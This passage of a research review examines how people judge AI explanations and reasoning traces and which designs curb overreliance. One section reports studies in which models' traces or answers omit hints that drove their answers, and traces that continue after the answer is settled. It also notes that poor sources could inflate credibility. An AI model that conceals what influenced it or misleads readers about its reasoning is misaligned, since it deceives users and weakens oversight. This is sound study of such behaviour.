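| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | Conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | No clear difference |
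| Goel | Expert or layperson | Political misconceptions | No gain, while the expert label helped |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student or trainee | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Less persuasive |
| Tomaino | Another participant | Everyday opinions | More persuasive |

#### Is there little content to judge?

Authority should matter most when people can't judge the message itself. If you think a claim is as likely to be true as false and you can't check it, you should be 90% confident when it comes from a source that is right 90% of the time, and 60% confident when the source is right 60% of the time. If you then examine the argument and find independent evidence that is 19 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, your confidence should rise to about 99.4% with the better source and 96.6% with the worse one, which shrinks the gap from 30 percentage points to about 3.

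Some of the evidence fits this. Gallegos et al. and Boissin et al. both used messages full of facts and found that the label had little effect. In Danry et al.'s headline experiment, trust in the AI predicted the effect of verdicts given without explanations, but not the added effect of explanations. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this.

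But a lack of content can't explain the whole pattern. Ballot and colleagues' participants had three rounds of detailed argument, and the label still mattered a good deal. Tomaino's results fit this explanation even less well, because the AI label helped in conversations but not with one-way messages, even though the messages gave people less to judge. None of the five experiments in the table varied the amount of content to see whether the label's effect changed.

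#### Is it a matter of opinion?

Tomaino's topics had no right answer to look up, which might have made people rely more on the source. But Gallegos and colleagues also asked for opinions, about policies most people hadn't thought much about, and the label had no clear effect.

An AI's views don't seem to influence people much on personal matters either. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 Americans chose what to do in a dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. People became more confident in their choice when an AI agreed with them, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so a friend's disagreement might have had just as little effect.

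People may even prefer a human source on matters of taste. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Longoni and Cian's "word-of-machine" effect, in which people preferred AI recommendations when they cared about a product's practical qualities and human ones when they cared about enjoyment. The type of question probably matters, but people don't generally give AI more authority than humans on matters of opinion.

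#### Do people behave differently?

The best-supported explanation is that a label matters when it changes how much people argue back. Tomaino's participants argued less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and it persuaded them more. After a partisan warning, the AI was less persuasive to DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, who argued back more. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, people used a slightly narrower vocabulary with the source labeled an AI than with the one labeled an expert, but just as many words that connect or qualify arguments, and the two were about equally persuasive.

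Ballot and colleagues asked people how much they had argued in their heads. Participants reported arguing slightly more with the AI than with the supposed human, although the difference could be chance. More arguing would also fit with the AI being less persuasive in that study. The results don't support the idea that people always argue less with an AI. People may not bother to argue about exercise with a machine whose opinion seems fixed, but may still defend a belief about vaccines that matters to them.

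It also matters who the supposed human is. Tomaino compared the AI with an ordinary participant with no special knowledge, while Boissin and colleagues and Gallegos and colleagues compared it with an expert. People might listen to an AI more than to an ordinary person, and as much as to an expert or slightly less. Ballot and colleagues' result is the exception, since people listened more to trainees than to the AI. Their participants distrusted COVID-19 vaccines, so some may have thought a chatbot would just repeat official advice and a student or trainee would be more independent.

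### Has the AI earned its authority?

Relying on a source's authority is sensible if that authority is based on a record of being right. People can learn little about that record from the label "AI-generated", because it could describe an answer from GPT-3 or from a far more accurate current model. They can learn even less from a conversational manner. The authority in Liao and Sundar's ginger example was not based on any such record.

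People can also trust an AI less for poor reasons. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful, and the warnings didn't make it any less accurate. Yet people who read the warnings ended up further from the economists' consensus than people who didn't. If ChatGPT had been arguing for the misconception, the same warnings would presumably have protected them from it.

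Whether the warnings help therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI moves people 10 points towards its answer, and a warning reduces that by 28% whether or not the answer is right. An AI that is right 90% of the time moves people 8 points towards the truth on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10), and the warning reduces that to 5.8. An AI that is right 30% of the time moves people 4 points away from the truth on average, and the warning reduces that to 2.9.

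Adjusting trust to an AI's record would avoid this problem, but people don't do it reliably. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research saw a model's record and abandoned the model even when it was the better forecaster. Participants in Jones and colleagues' research made little use of a chatbot's record unless they learned the correct answers as they went. Outside an experiment, people often never learn the correct answers, so they can keep trusting a chatbot more than its answers justify.

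## What happens when people see a model's reasoning?

Seeing a model's reasoning makes people slightly more likely to accept its answer. It can also help them find mistakes, but mostly ones visible in the text. People are much worse at noticing what the reasoning leaves out.

### What a "thinking" display shows

A model writes a reasoning trace because working through a problem in steps improves the answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes the model trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. The trace doesn't have to convince anyone, unlike a justification written for a reader.

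A model's reasoning trace doesn't have to be correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers in the right format, whatever the trace contained. A trace with a faulty step therefore received the same reward as a sound one if the final answer was right.

Most users of commercial models see a summary of the reasoning or nothing. Anthropic never gives developers the raw reasoning. A different model summarises it, and Anthropic's newer models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with summaries on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". These pages cover developers' access, so the companies' own apps may work differently. Some downloadable models show their full reasoning, including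 those covered in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

A summary of a model's reasoning can read like someone thinking aloud even though another model wrote it. In OpenAI's sample, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary includes the answer, Paris, and the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, but the model's answer is a single plain sentence. Users can't compare such a summary with the reasoning trace it summarizes.

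### Do traces reveal what drove the answer?

To test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful, researchers often ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor prefers that answer. If the model switches to the wrong answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

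*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports the best-known test of whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 downloadable models and found higher rates. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier result. Young thinks this increase is probably due to more explicit hints, more lenient scoring, and possibly an update to the model. A second scoring method put the overall rate at 82.6%, so the figures depend a lot on how the responses are scored.

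Models also acknowledged some kinds of influential hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of those that came from supposed unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The second kind changed only about 11% of answers, and some of those changes may have happened by chance, leaving no influence to acknowledge.

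Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less than someone who also reads the reasoning trace. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Keyword searches are crude, but that can't explain a gap this large.

Asking a model about its reasoning may not reveal what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge the influence of reasoning that appears in their traces, and found that they don't.

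A reasoning trace that omits a hint may be merely incomplete, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues. But if the model chose its answer because of a hint about a professor's supposed opinion, people need to know that when deciding whether to believe the answer.

Traces can also mislead people about when the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine downloadable models and found that they often kept writing after their internal activity showed they had settled on an answer. The rest of such a trace may look like deliberation without affecting the result. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that traces are more faithful when a model needs the written steps to solve the problem. A trace is therefore probably a better guide to how a model did a long calculation than to how it answered a question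 it could have answered immediately.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

The most informative experiment on how people respond to a model's reasoning is in Chen, Gao and Liang's *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), which asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave the most weight to personality fit determined who should be hired, and participants could learn the pattern from ten past decisions.

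For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had only education and experience to go on. For the next 20, participants also had a personality fit score, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. The researchers designed the task so the AI would be more accurate than people without this score and less accurate than people with it. For each candidate, participants decided on their own, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

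One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. A second group saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs with different reasons for the same decision.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
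| Accuracy gained from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants in all three groups relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did, but those who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less. The effect was a modest increase in agreement of about 4 percentage points, or less than one extra decision in 20.

Reasoning probably reduced accuracy even less than the table suggests. In the first half, when people and the AI had the same information, following the AI was a good idea, so reasoning slightly improved people's accuracy. This higher starting accuracy accounts for part of the smaller gain. In the extensive group, reasoning raised agreement with the AI by 2.0 points in the first half. If reasoning only moved people towards the AI, it can't have raised their accuracy by more than that. At least 1.2 points of the 3.2-point difference in accuracy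 gains (18.2 − 15.0) must then come from lower accuracy in the second half.

Showing three reasons instead of one made no clear difference, although in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident. The "AI is thinking" message stayed on screen for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear, so the wait can't explain why the brief reasoning was persuasive.

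But Chen, Gao and Liang had a model rewrite the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before showing it to participants. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons that supported the final decision, written as if the writer were still deciding. This removed most of the doubts and false starts that might have warned people about a weak recommendation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one-sided explanations written in the style of a trace than about raw traces. Those explanations may or may not resemble the summaries in commercial products.

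In one example, the AI rejected a candidate with little education and average experience because the company had once rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. Participants could check that this was true. But they also knew that the earlier candidate might have been a poor personality fit, which the AI had no information about. Reading the AI's argument closely would not have revealed this problem, because every statement in it was correct.

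### Do people notice errors in the reasoning?

Readers miss most omissions even when asked to look for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, an AI's verdict and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

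| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details, and trusted the system less as a result. They caught fewer than half of the missing steps, and some of those reports were probably guesses, since 15.5% of people reported errors where there were none. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common error in the ordinary reasoning of six models.

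A model can leave a hint out of its trace and still give a complete argument for the hinted answer. Readers would presumably find that omission even harder to notice than a missing step, which leaves a gap in the argument.

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who read reasoning without one (3.23), while those who noticed an error trusted it far less (1.99). People who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for faults, so this doesn't prove that noticing errors caused the distrust.

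The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Confident wording didn't clearly change trust or agreement. Similarly, assertive answers were no more persuasive than neutral ones in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to notice flaws. This may be partly right, since the drop was largest for missing steps. But the percentages for each tone seem to include reasoning without errors, because the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone average about 58%. Confident wording may therefore also have reduced false alarms, which would mean people were less suspicious in general, not just worse at finding real mistakes.

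### Do better-organised traces help?

A more structured reasoning trace may be easier to read without making errors easier to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six trace formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 had solved each problem correctly in every format, and the researchers inserted a single error into some of the traces.

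| Format | Preferred overall | Located the error | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the steps | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The most common of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

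Participants liked the version with a plan best, but they were much better at finding errors in plain steps. This may be because a plan gives readers more text to check and separates the reason for a step from the step itself. People also found most errors when the trace was divided into smaller problems, so structure wasn't always harmful.

The differences in false alarms are less reliable. The figures for plain steps and for the version with a plan probably reflect about two and five people respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors is too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from one model and a few inserted errors, mostly in arithmetic and logic problems.

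In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) took traces from DeepSeek-R1, one of the few models that show their full reasoning, and had another model divide them into phases with summaries. Readers could start with the summaries and click through to the original text. The 18 participants described DeepSeek-R1's strategy better with these displays than with plain text, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1.0. They also found the task easier.

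A good display didn't help participants judge whether the answer was correct. In each condition, 16 or 17 of the 18 participants judged it correctly, because the problems were easy enough to solve without help. One problem was to find how many clips a woman sells in total if she sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The study shows that a good display helps people follow a trace, but not whether it helps them find mistakes in a hard one.

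The displays showed how repetitive the traces were. On two of the three problems, the model spent 65% and 88% of its steps checking or refining an answer. One participant noticed that the model had already solved all three by the end of the second phase. Some people trusted the answer less after seeing so much hesitation, while most others said understanding the process made them more confident.

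### Evidence to inspect or a sign of effort?

A raw trace can give people useful evidence even when they can't solve the problem themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested traces and summaries alongside one-sided and two-sided explanations. People who had finished high school judged answers to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

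| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's abstract says that traces increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but in these results the raw trace increased acceptance only of right ones. People who saw the raw trace and people who saw reasons for and against were both 60.4% accurate overall. With 25 people in each group, some of the improvement could be chance, so the safest conclusion is that traces did no clear harm here and may have helped.

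Participants judged answers less accurately when they said that a raw trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer (55.8% correct) than when they said it hadn't (66.7%). They also accepted more answers when they found the trace helpful (86.7%, compared with 35.6%). They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

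Like other explanations, a trace works as evidence when a reader can check it. Readers can most easily catch errors that appear in the text, like a wrong calculation or a contradiction. Checking a summary works less well because the summary may leave out the step that went wrong. Checking can fail completely if the answer depended on something missing from the trace, like the professor's supposed opinion or the personality score that the hiring AI lacked.

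Readers who can't check the steps may still treat a long trace as a sign that the model worked hard. But OpenAI says its models use more reasoning on complex tasks, so a long trace may just mean the question was hard.

It isn't clear how often people make this mistake. In the hiring experiment, one paragraph of reasoning was about as persuasive as three, which suggests that people responded to a sensible reason rather than to the amount of work shown. A direct test would compare a real trace with an equally long one whose steps are unrelated to the answer. If both made people more likely to accept the answer, the appearance of effort would explain at least part of the effect.

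## What helps people accept good explanations and reject bad ones?

People get better at telling good explanations from bad ones when the explanations are easy to check. Linking to sources is the method with the best evidence. Several other methods mostly make people accept less of what an AI tells them, whether it is right or wrong.

Explanations can make people accept more of an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, and people accept 70% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. People then accept 49 right answers and reject 9 wrong ones, so they judge 58 correctly. If explanations raise acceptance to 80% for right and wrong answers alike, that total rises to 62. But if the AI gets only 30 answers right, the same change lowers the total from 42 to 38.

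Now suppose that explanations raise acceptance of right answers to 80% and lower acceptance of wrong ones to 60%. The score then rises by 10 points with either AI. The general formula, for an AI that is right a proportion *p* of the time, is:

score = *p* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

When people accept or reject answers instead of rating them, the equivalent of discernment is how much more often they accept right answers than wrong ones.

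Overreliance means accepting an AI's wrong answers. Researchers usually measure it as the share of those answers that people accept. This overstates the AI's influence, because people would have got some of the questions wrong by themselves. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions, for example, will agree with a wrong AI half the time.

### Why explanations often fail to help

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, and accepting every answer would have raised it to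 87%.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer.

The AI's help improved accuracy on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not clearly improve it further. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations generally led people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a human expert did no better than the AI's own.

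Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and learned to ignore the AI.

#### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. If it takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking.

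In five studies, a total of 731 participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's choice of exit, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance substantially on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. The published estimate appears to be on a log-odds scale. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were almost six times as high without the path.

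The format mattered too. Directions in words ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the highlighted path but were no better than no explanation. When the path instead turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

These results are strong for mazes, where a wrong explanation always contained a visible error, but a false explanation of a headline may contain none. The blue path is also hard to reproduce outside a maze, because a program can detect a crossed wall more easily than a misleading claim about vaccines.

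#### Verifiability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. If an AI shows its route through a maze, for example, a person can check the route faster than they could find one. Most explanations in the field instead list the factors that influenced the AI. Even a perfectly faithful list of the parts of a defendant's record that raised the predicted risk of reoffending doesn't let a judge verify the prediction.

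Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies and checked whether people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people also outperformed both when they were given only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

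The split is so clean partly because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, after the results were published. They also say that verifiability is a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgement. For example, they class Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations as not allowing verification, but a reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. In the 2026 LSAT experiment, explanations did help people reject wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues' explanations were at most two sentences long, and hardly any participants reported using them to check the AI, so they may have given readers too little to check.

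### Sources and visible contradictions

For most factual claims, the natural way to let people check an answer is to link to a source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such links with 308 Americans. Each participant used an invented assistant called Theta to help answer eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

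Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation from GPT-4o, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gap | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

Without any support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both. The increase was larger for right answers, but that difference could be due to chance.

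When Theta's answers came with sources, people accepted right answers about 6 percentage points more often and wrong ones 10 points less often. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and didn't just change how much they trusted Theta. People also took about 11 seconds longer when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. The delay may have been longer for wrong answers because people had to resolve a conflict between the source and the answer.

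In Kim and colleagues' data, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, and people opened at least one source in only 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click and 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open a source.

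When Theta was wrong, sources also raised average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 among people who got no explanation, which left many of them surer of a mistake. The links in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. A chatbot could therefore probably make its answers seem more credible by attaching poor sources.

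#### Contradictions

A contradiction in an explanation can help people notice that the answer is wrong. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which is about half, not the two-thirds needed for a "yes". People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

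The comparison rests on three questions that happened to produce contradictions, and those answers may have been less believable for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight contradictions for users, but didn't test this. Highlighting them may also become less useful as models improve. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on human approval, its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and evaluators caught fewer of them.

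### Raw evidence and two-sided explanations

Another approach is to show people the evidence without the AI's argument. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this with one-sided and two-sided explanations. Each of their 80 participants judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons."

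For each claim, one group saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A second group saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 generated from those passages. The verdict in these explanations was right for 78% of the claims. A third group saw a GPT-3.5 explanation of why the claim was true next to one of why it was false. A fourth group saw the passages and the same explanation as the second group.

| | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
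|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and with a one-sided explanation (74%), and the explanation saved them a minute and a half per claim, but the errors differed. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation misjudged 65% of the claims, compared with 51% for people with no help. Most of those errors would probably have happened without the explanation, which added 14 percentage points.

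People who saw both the explanation and the passages took longer than people who saw only the passages, and did not clearly do better than people who saw either one alone. But each group had only 16 people, so Si and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Two-sided explanations protected people from GPT-3.5's mistakes but also led them to miss many of its correct answers. This was partly because readers saw no verdict and had to work out which side was right, which was hard when both sides sounded informed. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. His rank was third in the supporting argument and fifth in the opposing one. A reader who didn't look it up could only guess which number was wrong.

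When two-sided explanations helped people, it was often because the model argued poorly. In 27% of the comments the researchers analysed, people noticed that both sides reached the same conclusion, because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side. A current model would presumably make a better case for the wrong side. But the same trade-off appeared in the 2026 experiment with exam problems, where people saw the AI's answer and the reasons for and against it.

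An explanation can also contrast the AI's choice with the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that such explanations taught people more about the task than one-sided ones did, without making their decisions less accurate. This benefit would last beyond a single answer, since more skilled people can catch more errors and need the AI less.

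### Questions instead of conclusions

An AI could also ask a question and let people reach the conclusion themselves. For the freeze-drying argument about vaccines, it might ask "If vaccine makers use energy, does it follow that they are the leading cause of climate change?" instead of explaining that "Using energy doesn't make vaccine production the leading cause of climate change."

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 210 people to judge whether statements were logically valid. Some got an AI's recommendation with an ordinary explanation, some got the explanation as a question, and some got no feedback. Those who got questions were better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups, and were keener to check the information elsewhere.

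The questions an AI asks about an argument, like explanations of LSAT questions, should help more with logic than with facts the reader would have to look up. The AI also has to choose which step to question, and if it has misunderstood the argument, it might draw attention away from the real flaw. People might also reject more flawed statements simply because they have become suspicious of every argument, so how often they accept sound ones matters just as much.

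Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends showing questions next to an AI's output. It also warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users. *Questions* (2025) proposes a "reflection machine" that would ask professionals about a pending decision and the machine's own recommendation. The paper offers a set of question types based partly on Socratic questioning.

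### Making people decide first

Once people have seen an AI's answer, they may never form a view of their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to prevent this with "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for checklists, pauses and other devices that interrupt snap judgements.

The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one by how much it reduced carbohydrates and how similar it tasted. In one forcing design, people made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they had to click a button to see it.

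People who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, but they still followed some when they would have chosen better alone. The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the least liked and trusted. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

The bigger problem is that forcing seems to have reduced trust in the AI in general. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment followed fewer right suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones. This is the opposite of the change in the opening example, and it helps only if the AI is wrong often enough.

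Deciding before seeing the AI's reasons can't be a complete defence against bad explanations. Many of the experiments on belief already have people answer first. In the headline and hiring experiments, for example, the AI's reasons still swayed people who had done so. Jordan and colleagues' survey experiments suggest that answering first offers slight protection at most.

### How often do people question an AI's answer?

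All of these remedies depend on people doing some checking, and they may do less of it in everyday use than in experiments. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify how users replied to 368,644 answers that contained something checkable. The answers came from real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, mostly between 2023 and 2025.

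Users questioned 28.7% of these answers. Some asked for support ("What is your source?"), and others disputed the answer or offered a correction. Users carried on without visible doubt after the other answers. Questioning made up about 22% of all replies in the data, including those that didn't engage with a checkable claim.

The true rate of checking could be higher or lower. The analysis would count someone who looked up the answer elsewhere and found it correct as accepting it, and would leave out anyone who read the answer and left without replying. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to donate them, and those people may not be typical. One reviewer agreed with about 90% of the model's labels for questioning, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

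The records also don't show whether users questioned the right answers or the wrong ones. If they questioned both equally, a rate of 28.7% would not help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A statistical model based on the style of the answer, including features such as hedges, links and disclaimers, predicted users' reactions only slightly better than chance (0.55 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5).

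The answers also gave people little to check. Phrases that invoked research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9% of the answers, while only 1.33% contained a web address. The gap is partly an artefact of the data, because the phrase detector made many mistakes and the saved records leave out sources that some products display. After correcting roughly for the detector's errors, Biswas and Lin still found that answers with such phrases were about 16 times as common as answers with a web address.

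Users who question an answer often ask the same assistant about it, which may not help much. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The study was very small, but in it follow-up prompts raised people's confidence more often than they corrected their answers.

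### Which remedies improve judgement?

The acceptance formula is one way to compare some of these remedies. The table shows how much each change to a one-sided explanation affected acceptance, in percentage points. The last column gives the AI accuracy above which people lose more by rejecting right answers than they gain by rejecting wrong ones.

| Change | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Lowers scores if the AI's accuracy is above |
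|---|---|---|---|
| Add sources (Kim and colleagues) | +1.7 | −5.9 | Never |
| Show sources instead (Kim and colleagues) | −4.8 | −14.6 | 75% |
| Add passages (Si and colleagues) | 0 | −8 | Never |
| Show passages instead (Si and colleagues) | −8 | −19 | 70% |
| Argue both sides, no verdict (Si and colleagues) | −14 | −21 | 60% |
| Argue both sides, answer shown (2026 exam problems) | −6.3 | −11.1 | 64% |

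In every row, acceptance of wrong answers fell by more than acceptance of right ones, so all of these changes may have improved discernment. The evidence is firm only for sources. Kim and colleagues' tests show that the effect of sources depended on whether Theta was right, at least when there was no explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people clearly accepted fewer answers when they saw two-sided explanations. Their discernment was also 7 points higher, but the published figures imply a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

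Highlighted paths also helped, since they reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes and made people more accurate overall. Questions look promising for helping people spot bad logic. Current evidence suggests that cognitive forcing mostly lowers trust. The same may be true of the verification button that Liao and Sundar tested only on wrong answers.

The last column matters more as models improve. An AI that is right 95% of the time is well above every cut-off in the table. If acceptance rates stayed the same, replacing its one-sided explanations with two-sided ones would lower people's scores by about 12 points, while adding sources would raise them by about 2. The rates would probably change, because all these experiments used hard questions and AIs that were wrong at least a fifth of the time. Still, it seems safer to add something checkable to an accurate AI's answer than to remove the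 answer. Changing what the AI says can also help. For example, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracy theories.

But counting every mistake equally is often wrong. For every 100 answers from that 95% accurate AI, two-sided explanations would make people reject about 13 more right answers and about one more wrong one. The explanations would be worth having only if accepting a wrong answer did at least roughly 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a question about a drug dose, but not for one about Joe Torre's place in baseball history.
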